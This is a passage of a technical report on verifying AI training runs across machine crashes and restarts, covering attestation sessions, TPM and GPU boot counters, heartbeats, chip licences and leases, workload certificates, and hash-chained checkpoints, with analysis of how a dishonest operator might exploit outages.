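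The operating system lies between the two. It survives a program crash, and it can record which programs start. To stop the operator from approving a modified operating system, Spina and colleagues have the platform vendor set the approved values for the kernel and the monitoring software, and customers cannot override them. Under an agreement, the verifier could approve these values instead of the vendor.

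Even so, a process restart without a reboot may raise no alarm although the job has changed. An operator could stop the declared run and start a different one in the same container, using the same launch program with another configuration file and dataset. The machine has not rebooted, so the session continues and the epoch numbers keep rising. The container matches its approved hash, and the monitoring software detects the start of a program on its list. Spina and colleagues warn that their measurements may miss code that a program loads or generates as it runs, which is common in Python, the language of most training software.

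A verifier could notice the change through the model weights. Under the draft, the machine checks weights as it decrypts them and should record a digest, a hash of the file, as evidence. This works well for a finished model, whose publisher can announce the correct digest in advance. A training run writes new weights at every checkpoint, so the digest would help only a verifier who already knew which checkpoint the run was supposed to load.

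Using all three kinds of heartbeat would at least narrow down the cause of an outage. If only the training program's heartbeat stops, the program has probably crashed or the operator has replaced it. If all three stop at once, the likely causes are a reboot, a power cut or a network fault.

### One reboot or several

Under MITRE's rule, a reboot, a crash recovery or a re-initialisation of the protected environment begins a new attestation session and resets the epoch counter. The verifier must discard all trust from the old session and accept the new one only after a complete check. Without this rule, an operator could get a machine approved, reboot it into different software and carry on under the old approval.

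The verifier can infer from the reset that a session has ended, but not how many times the machine has started since. Suppose the last report before an outage has epoch number 5,000, a new session opens 11 minutes later with number 1, and the operator declares one reboot. The verifier would see the same numbers if the machine had first started with unapproved software, computed something else for five minutes, and then rebooted into the approved software. The unapproved software never contacted the verifier, so it left no epoch numbers. Each reboot also clears the previous start's measurements, so the new session's evidence covers only the last start.

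A boot counter would close this hole, and many servers already have one in their Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component, often a separate chip, that stores measurements and signs reports. The TPM's clock data include a reset count, the number of TPM resets since someone last cleared the module, according to the tpm2-tools manual page *tpm2_readclock(1)*. Rebooting the server normally resets the TPM too. A separate restart count covers other events, such as shutdown commands to the TPM. *Class TPMS_TIME_INFO*, a page of programming documentation, lists the same data as part of TPM2_GetTime, a command that returns a signed statement of the time, so the verifier can get both counts signed by the TPM.

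Suppose the reset count is 41 in the last report before an outage and 43 in the first report after it. The operator declared one reboot, which should have brought the count to 42, so the machine must have started one more time than the operator declared. The mismatch shows the verifier which of many outages to ask about, but it doesn't prove cheating, because some firmware updates take several reboots and a machine with a hardware fault may fail to start on the first attempt.

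If the count rises by exactly one, only two software systems can have run during the gap, the old one until the reset and the new one after it, so the operator can't have started a third, unapproved system in between. The verifier has start-up measurements for both. But someone could still have altered the old system after its last report, and approved software can run jobs that the operator never declared.

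The operator can set the reset count to zero by clearing the TPM. The verifier would usually see the count fall, but an operator with enough time could reboot the machine until the count reached the expected value. The verifier would therefore have to treat any clearing as a break in the record, and could require the operator to declare it in advance.

A TPM on the server also misses any GPU reset that doesn't involve a reboot. On Lablup's cluster, error codes called for such resets more often than for reboots.

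### Boot claims for GPUs

A common format for reporting boots already exists. The IETF's *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, also known as RFC 9711, is an internet standard for the contents of attestation reports. Three of its optional entries, which the standard calls claims, bear on restarts:

- "uptime" gives the number of seconds since the last boot.
- "bootcount" gives the number of times the device has booted, and requires storage that survives a loss of power.
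- "bootseed" is a value created at each boot, so that reports from different boots look different.

Like a change in MITRE's epoch counter, a new boot seed shows that the machine has restarted but not how many times. The boot count gives the number of restarts, and uptime gives the time of the last one. In the example with the count of 43, an uptime of 180 seconds at 10:11 would place the last boot at about 10:08. Any undeclared system must then have run between 10:00 and 10:08, and booting it would have taken up part of that time.

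The standard also lets a report contain separate sections for the parts of a larger device, each with its own boot count. Values in one section do not apply to the others. A server's report could therefore show the host's boot count next to a count for each of its eight GPUs, and resetting one GPU would raise only that GPU's count.

Hardware makers don't have to include any of this. The Open Compute Project's *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token* adapts the standard to data-center devices, including AI accelerators. It requires only four claims, which cover freshness, debug status, the format in use and the measurements. Uptime, boot count and boot seed are optional, and the profile describes the optional claims as "typically non-verifiable" and mainly informational. An unverifiable boot count would be of little use against an operator with a reason to cheat, so the number has to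 come from protected hardware, as it does in a TPM.

Current NVIDIA GPUs do not appear to include a boot counter in their attestation. NVIDIA's list of GPU claims has none, and Intel's sample result for Blackwell GPUs contains no boot count, boot seed or uptime. The sample uses several of the standard's claim names, including those for device identity and debug status, so adding a boot count would not require a new format. The GPU would need protected storage for the count, and NVIDIA would have to include it in what the chip signs.

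The debug entry in Intel's sample also shows how little a report covers beyond the present moment. Its value is "disabled", which the IETF defines to mean that debugging is off now but may have been on earlier. A stronger value, "disabled-since-boot", means that debugging has been off since the device started. Spina and colleagues ask for the stronger assurance from the host platform but do not list it among their GPU evidence.

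Until GPUs have their own counter, software on the host could do some of the counting. Gu and colleagues found that a GPU and its driver have to agree on a new shared secret after a reset. Approved software in the protected virtual machine could count these exchanges and report the total. An operator could avoid this count by rebooting the server into other software, but that would raise the TPM's reset count. Together, the two counts would cover most cases, but they would miss a technician moving a GPU to another server for a few hours.

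### What NVIDIA requires after a reset

NVIDIA's published guidance deals with resets only indirectly. Its *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* for confidential containers, which run inside protected virtual machines, lists node reboots, container restarts and GPU resets among the events that an operator's runbook, or manual of procedures, covers. An appendix of the same title for confidential virtual machines has a similar list. Neither appendix has a separate rule that a GPU must attest again after a reset, and none of their acceptance tests involves a reset.

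In both appendices, a key service instead releases a model's decryption key only after attestation succeeds. If the GPU is not in confidential mode, or the key service is down, the workload does not start. A workload that loses its key in a restart therefore has to pass attestation again before it can continue, whatever caused the restart.

This protects a company that runs its model on someone else's machines. It does much less against an operator who owns both the model and the machines, because that operator can keep a copy of the weights that needs no key from the service. The requirement would bind a training operator only if the run depended on a key, or permission to run, that the verifier controlled.

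The key service's records would still help a verifier. NVIDIA advises operators to keep an audit trail of each key release and attestation decision. A verifier with access to it could compare the number of times the declared workload requested its key with the boot count. In the example where the count rose by two, a single key request would suggest that one boot ran something else or failed before the workload started.

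MITRE's reboot rule is stricter than NVIDIA's guidance, but it isn't entirely clear how the rule applies to GPUs. Spina and colleagues treat a GPU in confidential mode as its own protected environment, so a GPU reset would seem to count as a re-initialisation and begin a new session. They don't say this explicitly, or say whether the session would end for that GPU alone or for the whole machine. A verifier would have to settle both points before a run began, since GPU resets are a routine repair.

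### Missed heartbeats as a sign of tampering

Researchers have used heartbeats for longer in device swarms, large groups of small connected devices such as factory sensors. *DARPA* (2016), by Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues, treats a missed heartbeat as a sign that someone might have physically attacked the device. The title stands for "Device Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks", not the US defence agency. To cut into a chip and extract its secret keys, an attacker has to switch the device off or take it away, and the paper estimates that this absence can last from several hours to weeks. Frequent heartbeats would expose it.

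In their protocol, each device regularly sends a signed and dated heartbeat to its neighbours, which pass it on to theirs. Every device logs the heartbeats it receives, and the verifier later collects the logs. Let t be the time between heartbeats, δ the largest difference between any two clocks, and d the longest delay in delivering a message. A device can then be away unnoticed for at most t + 2δ + d, because it could send one heartbeat as early, and the next as late, as the rules allow. If an attack always takes longer than this, at least one heartbeat from an attacked device will be missing. In simulations with slow wireless links, a round of heartbeats among 1,000 devices took about 13 seconds.

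In a training cluster with heartbeats every 60 seconds, and clock differences and delays of one second each, the longest unnoticed absence would be 63 seconds, far less than the hours an attack on the chip would take. The same reasoning helps honest operators. If GPUs take as long to break into as the devices Ibrahim and colleagues had in mind, a verifier could rule out this kind of tampering during an 11-minute outage. It would have more reason to inspect a machine after the longest manual recovery on Lablup's cluster, which took 53 hours. Tampering is a serious concern because an operator who extracted a GPU's signing key could forge its later reports, including any boot count.

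When machines often fail for innocent reasons, silence is weaker evidence of tampering. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that broken devices and lost messages will cause false alarms, and they give priority to never missing an attack. In a large training cluster, false alarms would far outnumber real ones. Meta's engineers expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, which is 80 a day or 2,400 a month. If each failure silenced one machine and the operator tampered with one machine a month, only about one silence in 2,400 would be due to tampering. Lablup's cluster had about nine failures a month, so the share there would be one in ten, and an inspector could investigate every case. Meta's replica repairs could add many more false alarms. If each repair silenced all of the roughly 1,000 machines in a replica, there would be about 80,000 silences a day.

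Sorting outages by length would make the list manageable, but only for physical attacks. An undeclared workload has no minimum duration, and a machine can start computing as soon as it has rebooted. The verifier therefore needs a boot count for short outages and physical inspection of a few long ones.

Another assumption behind the swarm protocol, that at least one device escapes physical attack and keeps an honest log, fails in a data center because the operator has physical access to every machine. The verifier therefore has to keep the log itself. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that malware could defeat their protocol by changing a device's clock so that late heartbeats looked punctual, and concluded that each device needs a clock that software can't alter. A verifier of training runs can avoid this problem by recording each heartbeat's arrival time on its own clock instead of relying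 on the time the machine reports.

Later swarm protocols differ in how they treat a device that returns after going offline. In *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks*, Kohnhäuser, Büscher and colleagues (2017) proposed having a single leader device send out the heartbeats. A device must prove it has the previous heartbeat to receive the next, so a device that misses one can't get any more. This is simple and hard to cheat, but in a training cluster it would lock out every machine that rebooted until someone re-enrolled it. At 80 failures a day, re-enrolment would become routine, and an operator could slip a modified machine in among the others.

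*On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* describes a gentler arrangement.

Some protocols compared in this 2024 study start heartbeats only after a device has failed to take part in attestation, and they treat the device as suspect only if it stays missing for a set time. A verifier could set that time slightly longer than an ordinary repair takes.

*PADS* (2018), another swarm protocol, marks a device "Compromised" if it responds with the wrong software and "Unknown" if it doesn't respond. This fits training clusters better than MITRE's rule, which records an unresponsive machine as failed. "Unknown" still can't be treated as harmless, because a compromised device may ignore requests to avoid detection. A machine could remain "Unknown" until the operator supplied a repair record and a boot count that matched it, and the verifier could send an inspector if neither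 arrived within a few days.

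## Leases across a restart: licences that let a chip run for a limited time

After a missed heartbeat, the verifier knows that contact has ended, but the machine may still be computing. With a lease, the machine's permission to run ends as well. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the idea for networks where many computers keep copies of the same files.

In their system, a workstation that fetches a file also gets a lease on it for, say, ten seconds. Until the lease runs out, the workstation can reuse its copy without checking with the file server, because the server won't let anyone change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation stops responding, the server waits for the lease to run out and then allows the change. It doesn't need to find out whether the workstation crashed or only lost its connection.

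A shorter lease limits the delay after a failure but increases traffic. In Gray and Cheriton's file system, a ten-second lease cut checking traffic to a tenth of its level without leases, and longer terms saved little more. Gray and Cheriton could assume that workstations were honest and had reasonably accurate clocks. A verifier can't assume either when the operator may want to cheat, so the chip itself has to enforce the lease.

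### Who issues the licence and what the chip checks

In January 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the think tank RAND proposed a similar scheme for AI chips, called offline licensing. A chip would stop working unless it had an up-to-date licence, so a stolen or smuggled chip would soon be useless. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) develops the idea into a design that a chip maker could deliver as a firmware update.

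In this design, each licence is a small file that a regulator signs with a private key. It contains a chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that time the chip's work. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last six to eight days on a chip running at 1.5 to 2 billion cycles a second.

When the chip starts, or uses up its allowance of cycles, it looks in its memory for another licence. It checks that the licence's ID matches its own, that the allowance is reasonable and that the signature is valid under the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. The licence number must also be higher than any the chip has used. The chip then records that number and counts down the cycles. At zero it halts until it has a new licence.

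The licence number prevents replay, the reuse of an old licence. This only works if the operator can't alter the record of used numbers, so Petrie suggests keeping it in eFuses, which a chip can't restore once blown. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of them to spare. A chip without protected storage could instead generate a random number at every start, and the regulator would sign a licence valid only for that number.

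Petrie would leave licensing decisions to regulators, since a chip maker might not want the bad publicity of refusing a customer. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from, for example, two-thirds of a group of regulators. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, extend this to treaties, where all or most of a group of governments would have to sign. They also explain that licences must expire because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block any order to stop, so the only reliable way to shut it down remotely is to stop renewing its licence.

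### Licences that expire at a set time

A time licence is the type of licence closest to Gray and Cheriton's lease. Suppose a chip receives a 24-hour lease at 09:55, its machine fails at 10:00, and the job restarts at 10:11. The lease is still valid, and would also be valid after a 1.9-hour outage, Lablup's median time for automatic recovery. Afterwards, the verifier knows only that the chip had permission to run, not whether it ran anything during the outage, or what it ran.

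A 5-minute lease renewed just before the failure at 10:00 expires at 10:05. If the chip enforces the lease properly, it can't have computed anything between 10:05 and its next renewal at 10:11, whatever software the operator loaded. The verifier can rule out hidden work for six of the 11 minutes, which it could not do with heartbeats alone. It still can't tell what the chip did in the first five minutes.

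The table shows what shorter leases require for 100,000 chips. The last two columns give the longest time a chip could compute unseen if it renewed its lease just before the outage.

| Lease | Average renewals per second | Possible computing in an 11-minute outage | Possible computing in a 1.9-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 333 | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 28 | 11 minutes | 1 hour |
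| 24 hours | 1.2 | 11 minutes | 1.9 hours |

Average load is a poor guide to how much equipment a verifier needs. If a power cut makes every chip request a licence at once, a service that can handle only 1.2 requests a second will take a full day to get the cluster running again. Chips would also have to renew a little early to avoid stopping, which adds to the load. If every chip renewed its 5-minute lease at the halfway point, the load would double to 667 requests a second.

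After a restart, a chip also has to work out whether its lease has expired. Without a clock that keeps running while the power is off, it can't distinguish an 11-minute outage from an 11-day one, so the operator might be able to reuse an expired lease. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists accurate timekeeping as a requirement for any rule that depends on time. A simpler solution is to cancel the lease at every power-on and make the chip obtain a new one, so that it never needs to measure an outage.

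Even then, the verifier must decide when the lease starts. If a five-minute lease starts when the licence reaches the chip, the operator could hold back a licence issued at 10:00 until 10:06, and the chip would run until 10:11 although the verifier expected it to stop by 10:05. The chip should instead count from when it generated the random number for its request, so that any delay in delivery uses up the lease.

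The verifier's own system can crash too. Gray and Cheriton propose that a recovering server wait until every lease it might have granted has expired. If a verifier lost its records and its leases lasted 5 minutes, it would know within five minutes that any chip it had not licensed since the crash must have stopped. With 24-hour leases, it would have to wait a day.

### Licences that count operations

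A metered licence allows a fixed amount of work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes it as a temporary password that unlocks, for example, a set number of operations or memory transfers, after which the chip slows or shuts down. A chip that is off does no work, so in principle an outage of any length leaves the allowance unchanged, and the licence needs no clock.

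In the published designs, a chip loses its unused allowance when it loses power. To keep the allowance, Petrie's firmware design would need memory that the chip can rewrite but an attacker can't. Fuses wouldn't work because the remaining allowance changes constantly. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip, each controlling an essential function such as addition or data routing. At power-on, each block sets its allowance to zero and generates a new random number, and its function stays off until a licence for that number arrives.

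If each licence uses up one fuse, frequent restarts could exhaust the supply. This would hardly matter on Lablup's cluster, where each machine failed less than twice a year on average. The largest runs could restart far more often. In Meta's system, with a failure every 18 minutes and about a dozen replicas, each replica would restart 6.7 times a day. If each restart reset all the replica's GPUs and cancelled their licences, a chip with 100 spare fuses would use them up in 15 days. One version of Petrie's security blocks has 2,000 fuses, enough for a licence every day for five years, but at this rate they would last ten months.

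Random numbers don't wear out, so they suit a cluster that restarts often, but they require more signatures because each security block needs its own licence. Petrie expects a chip to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, which at 16 bytes each is consistent with somewhat under 1,000 blocks. With 1,000 blocks per chip, 100,000 chips would need about 333,000 signatures a second for 5-minute licences, or about 1,200 a second for 24-hour licences. If several governments had to sign, each would have to produce this many signatures.

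Cancelling the allowance at power-on can also help the verifier detect restarts. If the verifier renews licences only on a fixed schedule, a request at any other time probably means that a chip lost its allowance in a restart. The verifier could count these requests, which would partly make up for the lack of a boot counter in current NVIDIA GPUs. The count would miss a chip that booted into other software without requesting a licence, but that chip couldn't compute anything.

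An operator could also lie about restarts to collect extra licences. Suppose a chip is halfway through licence 58 when the operator falsely reports a crash and requests licence 59 as a replacement. If the verifier agrees, the operator has a spare licence to use later, perhaps after the authorities have stopped issuing new ones. To counter stockpiling, Petrie proposes that regulators demand attested proof that a chip has used its earlier licences. That would limit the operator to one spare, because the chip's record would still show 58 the next time the operator claimed a crash.

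If a chip's meter did survive power loss, the chip could sign its reading just before and just after an outage, and the difference would show the verifier how much it had computed in between. A time licence can't show that. Petrie's firmware counts clock cycles because they track how long a chip is in use, but a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second gets through about a trillion in 11 minutes whether it is training a model or waiting. A count of arithmetic operations could distinguish training from waiting.

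NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power use, and RAND suggested adding a limit set by the licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers this the cheapest way to meter chips but the weakest against a determined operator, because NVIDIA built the counters for debugging and software can reach them through the firmware.

### Licences for a named job

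A licence could also be limited to a particular workload. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues describe chips that would carry out certain kinds of training only if the authorities had signed an approval for that run. Petrie's paper on security blocks leaves licences for specific model weights or workloads to future work. There doesn't seem to be a detailed design yet, so the effect of a restart has to be inferred from how training runs recover.

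Because a run's weights change with every checkpoint, a licence issued at the start can't list the states the run might later resume from. The verifier would have to issue a new licence for each restart, specifying the checkpoint and the chips that may load it. To identify the checkpoint, the verifier would need a commitment the operator published before the failure. It should probably accept any of the last few checkpoints, since the newest may be damaged.

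If the chips enforced such a licence, the verifier would know that the run had resumed from an approved state, which a time-limited or metered licence can't establish. The licence would not cover the outage, when the chips might have done other work under their old permission. Checking what the chips loaded at the restart would not be enough either, because an operator could load the approved checkpoint and replace it a minute later. The licence would also have to cover the training code, and the chip would have to keep checking after the restart.

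Checking is difficult because the operator can disguise what a chip is working on. Baker and colleagues warn that a forbidden model could be encoded in data that looks harmless, and they regard identifying weights and training data inside a chip as an unsolved problem. Fast recovery also makes checking harder, because a system such as PHOENIX resumes without a saved checkpoint that the licence could specify.

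Spare machines need some planning under any of these schemes. A verifier couldn't easily copy Lablup's floating software licences, because Petrie's design ties each licence to one chip to stop an operator from running thousands of chips on a single licence. The verifier could instead license the spares in advance, but they could then compute while they wait.

### Certificates that must reach the verifier

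Baker and colleagues suggest a way to make licences depend on evidence of past work. In their scheme, approved system software on the chip signs a certificate for each workload, recording its code, model and data. An operator might hide a certificate that revealed a violation, so chips would regularly send their certificates to the verifier and lose some functions if the verifier did not confirm receipt in time. Petrie and Aarne describe a similar arrangement, in which a chip gets a new licence only after auditors have received evidence about how the operator used the chip.

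This works well while the chip keeps running, but problems arise if it crashes before sending all its certificates. Baker and colleagues don't discuss this case. They do list several places to keep certificates, and what happens to the unsent ones depends on which place the designers choose.

If the certificates are in ordinary chip memory, a reset destroys them. The chip rarely has time to send them first, since most faults come without warning. Suppose a chip reports every hour and crashes 50 minutes after its last report. The verifier will never get a certificate for those 50 minutes, and the restarted chip has none left to send, so the rule about confirmations has no effect. An operator could exploit this by running undeclared work for 50 minutes and then resetting the machine.

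Baker and colleagues also consider keeping the certificates in memory and requiring the chip to stay powered. The verifier could send the chip a password at start-up and later ask for it back. A reset would erase the password, so the verifier would learn that the memory had been lost, but not whether it had held any certificates. On a cluster where machines restart every day, passwords would be lost so often that the verifier could infer little from a missing one.

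Protected storage that survives power loss avoids the problem. The chip could store the certificates there, or only a count of them. If the chip reports a count of 412 after a crash and the verifier has received only 411 certificates, the verifier can ask for the missing one. An honest operator could keep copies of the signed certificates on an ordinary disk and hand it over, since the signature prevents any changes. To catch a workload that the crash cut short, the count has to rise when the work starts, and Baker and colleagues suggest including certificates that the chip is still producing.

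The verifier would also need a rule for certificates that nobody can recover. If it refused to license the chip, an accidental crash could put a GPU permanently out of service. If it always licensed the chip anyway, operators could delete evidence by crashing machines. It could allow each machine a few lost certificates a year and inspect machines that exceeded the limit. Reporting every five minutes would reduce the loss from each crash to about five minutes of work, but would require as many messages as a 5-minute lease.

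### Clocks, outages and untested hardware

An operator can try to stretch a lease by slowing the chip's clock. Gray and Cheriton noted that a client with a slow clock keeps using a lease that has expired by the server's clock, while a client with a fast clock only renews too often. Petrie proposes comparing several clocks or meters on the same chip and cancelling the rest of the licence if they disagree. An honest operator would occasionally lose a licence to a faulty reading, which is a minor problem if renewal takes seconds.

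Restarts also give an attacker more chances to bypass the licence. Secure boot checks the firmware's signature each time a chip starts. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which someone installs altered firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage at the moment of the check, so that the check passes by mistake. The security blocks are meant to make this impractical, since an attacker would have to fool thousands of separate circuits at once. Petrie also proposes detectors that cancel a block's allowance when they sense such a disturbance.

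Availability is a more practical worry for honest operators. With 5-minute leases, a six-minute verifier outage would stop every chip in the cluster. Petrie therefore recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as backup. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes a similar case for military and other isolated sites, where chips could check licences offline and operators could renew them by physical delivery.

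Longer licences don't fully solve the problem if every restart cancels them. A data center that loses both its power and its outside connection would restart with all its chips locked, even if their licences had three days left. The verifier could place a signing device on site, guarded by both sides, so that chips could get new licences without an outside connection.

Availability is also a political problem, because whoever issues the licences can shut down a rival's computing. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues suggest letting chips fall back to a basic set of permitted uses, such as work on small clusters, when a licence lapses. Baker and colleagues would go further by letting a few of the operator's own chips approve licence requests while the verifier monitors all communication with them. The verifier could see each request but not refuse it. This may be enough for restarts, since the verifier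 mainly needs to know when a chip went down and came back. An outage on the verifier's side would also no longer stop the training run. However, the lease would no longer limit hidden computing, because the operator could renew it at any time.

The largest obstacle is that nobody has tested these licences on AI chips at scale. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware version could be ready within a year, partly because NVIDIA's H100 already seemed to have the necessary security features. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) reports that the mechanism does not exist on current hardware, and that chips without suitable firmware can't get it later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes on-chip metering as a research problem with no working prototype.

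Some of the parts these licences need are already in wide use. Baker and colleagues note that secure boot on iPhones, for example, has become much harder to defeat than it was in the early 2010s. But they also cite cases in which individual researchers with small budgets broke leading companies' security features, and they doubt that current AI chips would withstand an attack by a state. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantees would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work.

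## Tying the resumed run to the interrupted one: committed checkpoints

Heartbeats and leases track a machine over time, so an outage always leaves a gap that the verifier has to explain some other way. A verifier can also track the work itself, by checking that the sequence of checkpoints is consistent across a crash. If it is, the verifier can trust the model's history no matter how long the machines were off.

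### Snapshots, transcripts and re-running

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) applies this idea to agreements on AI. Firmware on each chip would interrupt the chip's work at random moments, copy the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory to the host machine, and hash the copy. The moments have to be random because an operator who knew them could put fake weights into memory just beforehand. The chip would either keep the hash in permanent storage that only the firmware can write to, or sign it, send it to a server that the verifier trusts, and wait for the server to confirm receipt before continuing. Once the hash reaches either place, it survives a crash.

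The operator must also keep a transcript of each run, containing the code and settings, the training data in order, and a series of checkpoints. When inspectors find a hash on a chip, the operator must show which run produced it. The verifier then picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, re-runs the training between them and compares the results. To protect trade secrets, this would happen on a small offline cluster that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests the same kind of partial re-running for compute accounting.

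In his example, Shavit assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days. Inspectors would then need to check about 770 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching an owner of 100,000 chips who carries out a forbidden run of about 10^25 operations.

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the re-running method to help companies prove that they had trained a model that someone else claimed. The trainer saves the weights every k steps and records which data it used. The verifier starts from one saved set of weights, repeats the k steps, and accepts the record if the result is within a distance δ of the next saved set. The verifier needs this tolerance because GPUs rarely give exactly the same result twice. To save effort, it checks only the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, where forgeries are easier to spot.

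Jia and colleagues allow a run to start from existing weights if those weights come with their own proof. They call this a chain of trust. A restart should continue the old proof instead of starting a new one, because an honest chain passes only if every proof in it passes. If each recovery started a new proof and honest proofs passed 99.9% of the time, an honest run with 103 recoveries, like the one in the Beam report, would fail about one time in ten.

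The operator also has to declare the restart as a continuation, because Shavit expects cheaters to report one long run as several short ones, each "initialized" where the last one ended. Shavit's proposed defence requires every new run to start from random weights generated from a short seed, which the verifier can check. A run that reloads a checkpoint would fail this test unless the verifier knew which run the checkpoint came from.

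Restarts also make it easier for an operator to hide "glue-ing", Baker and colleagues' term for presenting pieces of different runs as consecutive parts of one. Only the joins are false, so a verifier who samples at random will probably miss them. The operator could put each join at a declared restart, where the verifier already expects an interruption.

The verifier could re-run every segment that contains a restart. On Lablup's cluster, 480 GPUs trained for about 2.2 hours between checkpoints, so re-running each segment would take about 1,070 GPU-hours. Covering all 17 failures would take about 3% of the cluster's GPU-hours over the 55 days. Re-running doesn't work for the largest runs, because with a failure every 18 minutes and a checkpoint every half hour, most segments would contain a restart and the verifier would have to repeat most of the training.

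Baker and colleagues instead recommend testing every segment with methods that need little compute. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) includes several, such as plotting how far the weights move between checkpoints, since a join between unrelated runs should produce a jump. Another checks whether the model has partly memorised the data it saw most recently. Researchers have done only limited experiments on these tests, and new attacks may get past them. Shavit adds that an operator who knows the true history and is willing to use more compute on a forgery than on the original run is harder to catch than the thief Jia and colleagues had in mind.

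### Proving steps without revealing the model

Re-running requires a cluster that rival states both trust, which may be hard to arrange. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for one, because it can show that a calculation is correct without revealing the inputs. Shavit thought such proofs too inefficient for training billion-parameter models, and Baker and colleagues reported that they would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

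In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued that the extra cost could be 2–10%. Most of the saving comes from proving small random samples of the work after the GPUs have done it. Before training, the operator publishes a single hash that covers the training specification, the dataset and the starting weights. The specification itself stays private. During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results per layer at every step, and separate devices hash the traffic between machines. The operator then produces three kinds of proof:

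- **Starting proof.** The verifier picks random examples from the dataset after the operator has published the hash. The operator runs one training step on them and proves that the step followed the specification.
- **Step proofs.** The verifier picks a step and some random entries in one of its results. The operator repeats the calculation and proves that the entries match the published hashes and that the arithmetic is right. With 4,605 entries, an error that affects at least 1% of a result has almost no chance of escaping.
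- **Running claims.** The operator commits in advance to a limit, for example on the total number of operations. Each step proof adds that step's operations to a running total and shows that the total is still under the limit.

The table gives the estimated costs for a run the size of Llama 3 405B with a budget of $100 million.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Making GPU results exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% of the training budget |
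| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% |
| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps (81 TB) | Under 0.1% |
| About 10,600 step proofs, mostly small | $326,000, or 0.33% |
| Proving one complete step | $14,000 (7 hours on 1,024 GPUs) |

Only the first row is based on a measurement of whole training steps, made with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proofs are usually harder for training than for running a finished model, because training takes a long time, is often random, and carries its state from step to step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to change each weight, for a full language model in the number formats that GPUs use. They call this the riskiest part of their plan and estimate that a deployable proof of concept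 would take about three years. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several sites, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word.

*zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) lets an operator prove only that a committed set of weights reaches a claimed score on a public set of texts. The proof can include a reference checkpoint to compare two states of a model. It could show that a resumed model performs as well as the interrupted one, but a different model might also reach the same score.

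Sampling steps has the same weakness as sampling segments. Checking 1,000 random steps will miss every error only about four times in 100,000 if 1% of the steps are wrong, but it has just a 1% chance of finding a single wrong step in a run of 100,000. A false join at a restart is a single wrong step, so the verifier should always check the first step after a restart. Proving that step in full for each of the 466 interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run would cost about $6.5 million, or 6.5% of the budget. Smaller proofs of selected layers would cost much less.

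### A hash chain through a crash

A hash chain records the order of the checkpoints. In a simple version, the operator publishes one link each time the run saves a checkpoint. The link for checkpoint 8 would be

C₈ = H(C₇ ‖ H(W₈) ‖ H(D₈) ‖ H(P₈))

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that the operator joins the items end to end before hashing them. C₇ is the previous link. W₈ is the new checkpoint, D₈ is the training data since checkpoint 7, in order, and P₈ is the code and settings. The operator publishes only C₈ and keeps the rest for later checks. If anyone changes an earlier checkpoint, every later link changes too.

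Published designs differ in what goes into each link. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the operator adds a link at every training step, made from the previous link, a hash of the weight change, and a record that includes the step number and the data batch. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also add a link at every step, but theirs contains the previous link, a commitment to the weights and optimizer state, a hash of the network traffic, and the step number. The data and the specification enter this chain only once, through the hash the operator publishes before training.

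W must cover the whole checkpoint, including the optimizer state and the random-number state, or the operator could reload the right weights with altered optimizer statistics. The operator should also hash the model in a fixed order that doesn't depend on which chip held which piece, because the run may resume on a different arrangement of machines.

Suppose a run takes 20 seconds per step and saves a checkpoint every 400 steps, or about every 2.2 hours. It crashes halfway between checkpoints 7 and 8.

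| Event | Step the model has reached | Steps the chips have computed | Latest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run saves checkpoint 7 | 2,800 | 2,800 | C₇ |
| Run crashes | 3,000 | 3,000 | C₇ |
| Run reloads checkpoint 7 | 2,800 | 3,000 | C₇ |
| Run saves checkpoint 8 | 3,200 | 3,400 | C₈ |

When the run reloads checkpoint 7, the verifier confirms that the file matches C₇. The run repeats steps 2,801 to 3,000, continues to step 3,200 and saves checkpoint 8, and the operator publishes C₈. The verifier can re-run the segment between the two checkpoints like any other. C₈ does not depend on the time, so the link would be the same after an 11-minute outage or a 53-hour one.

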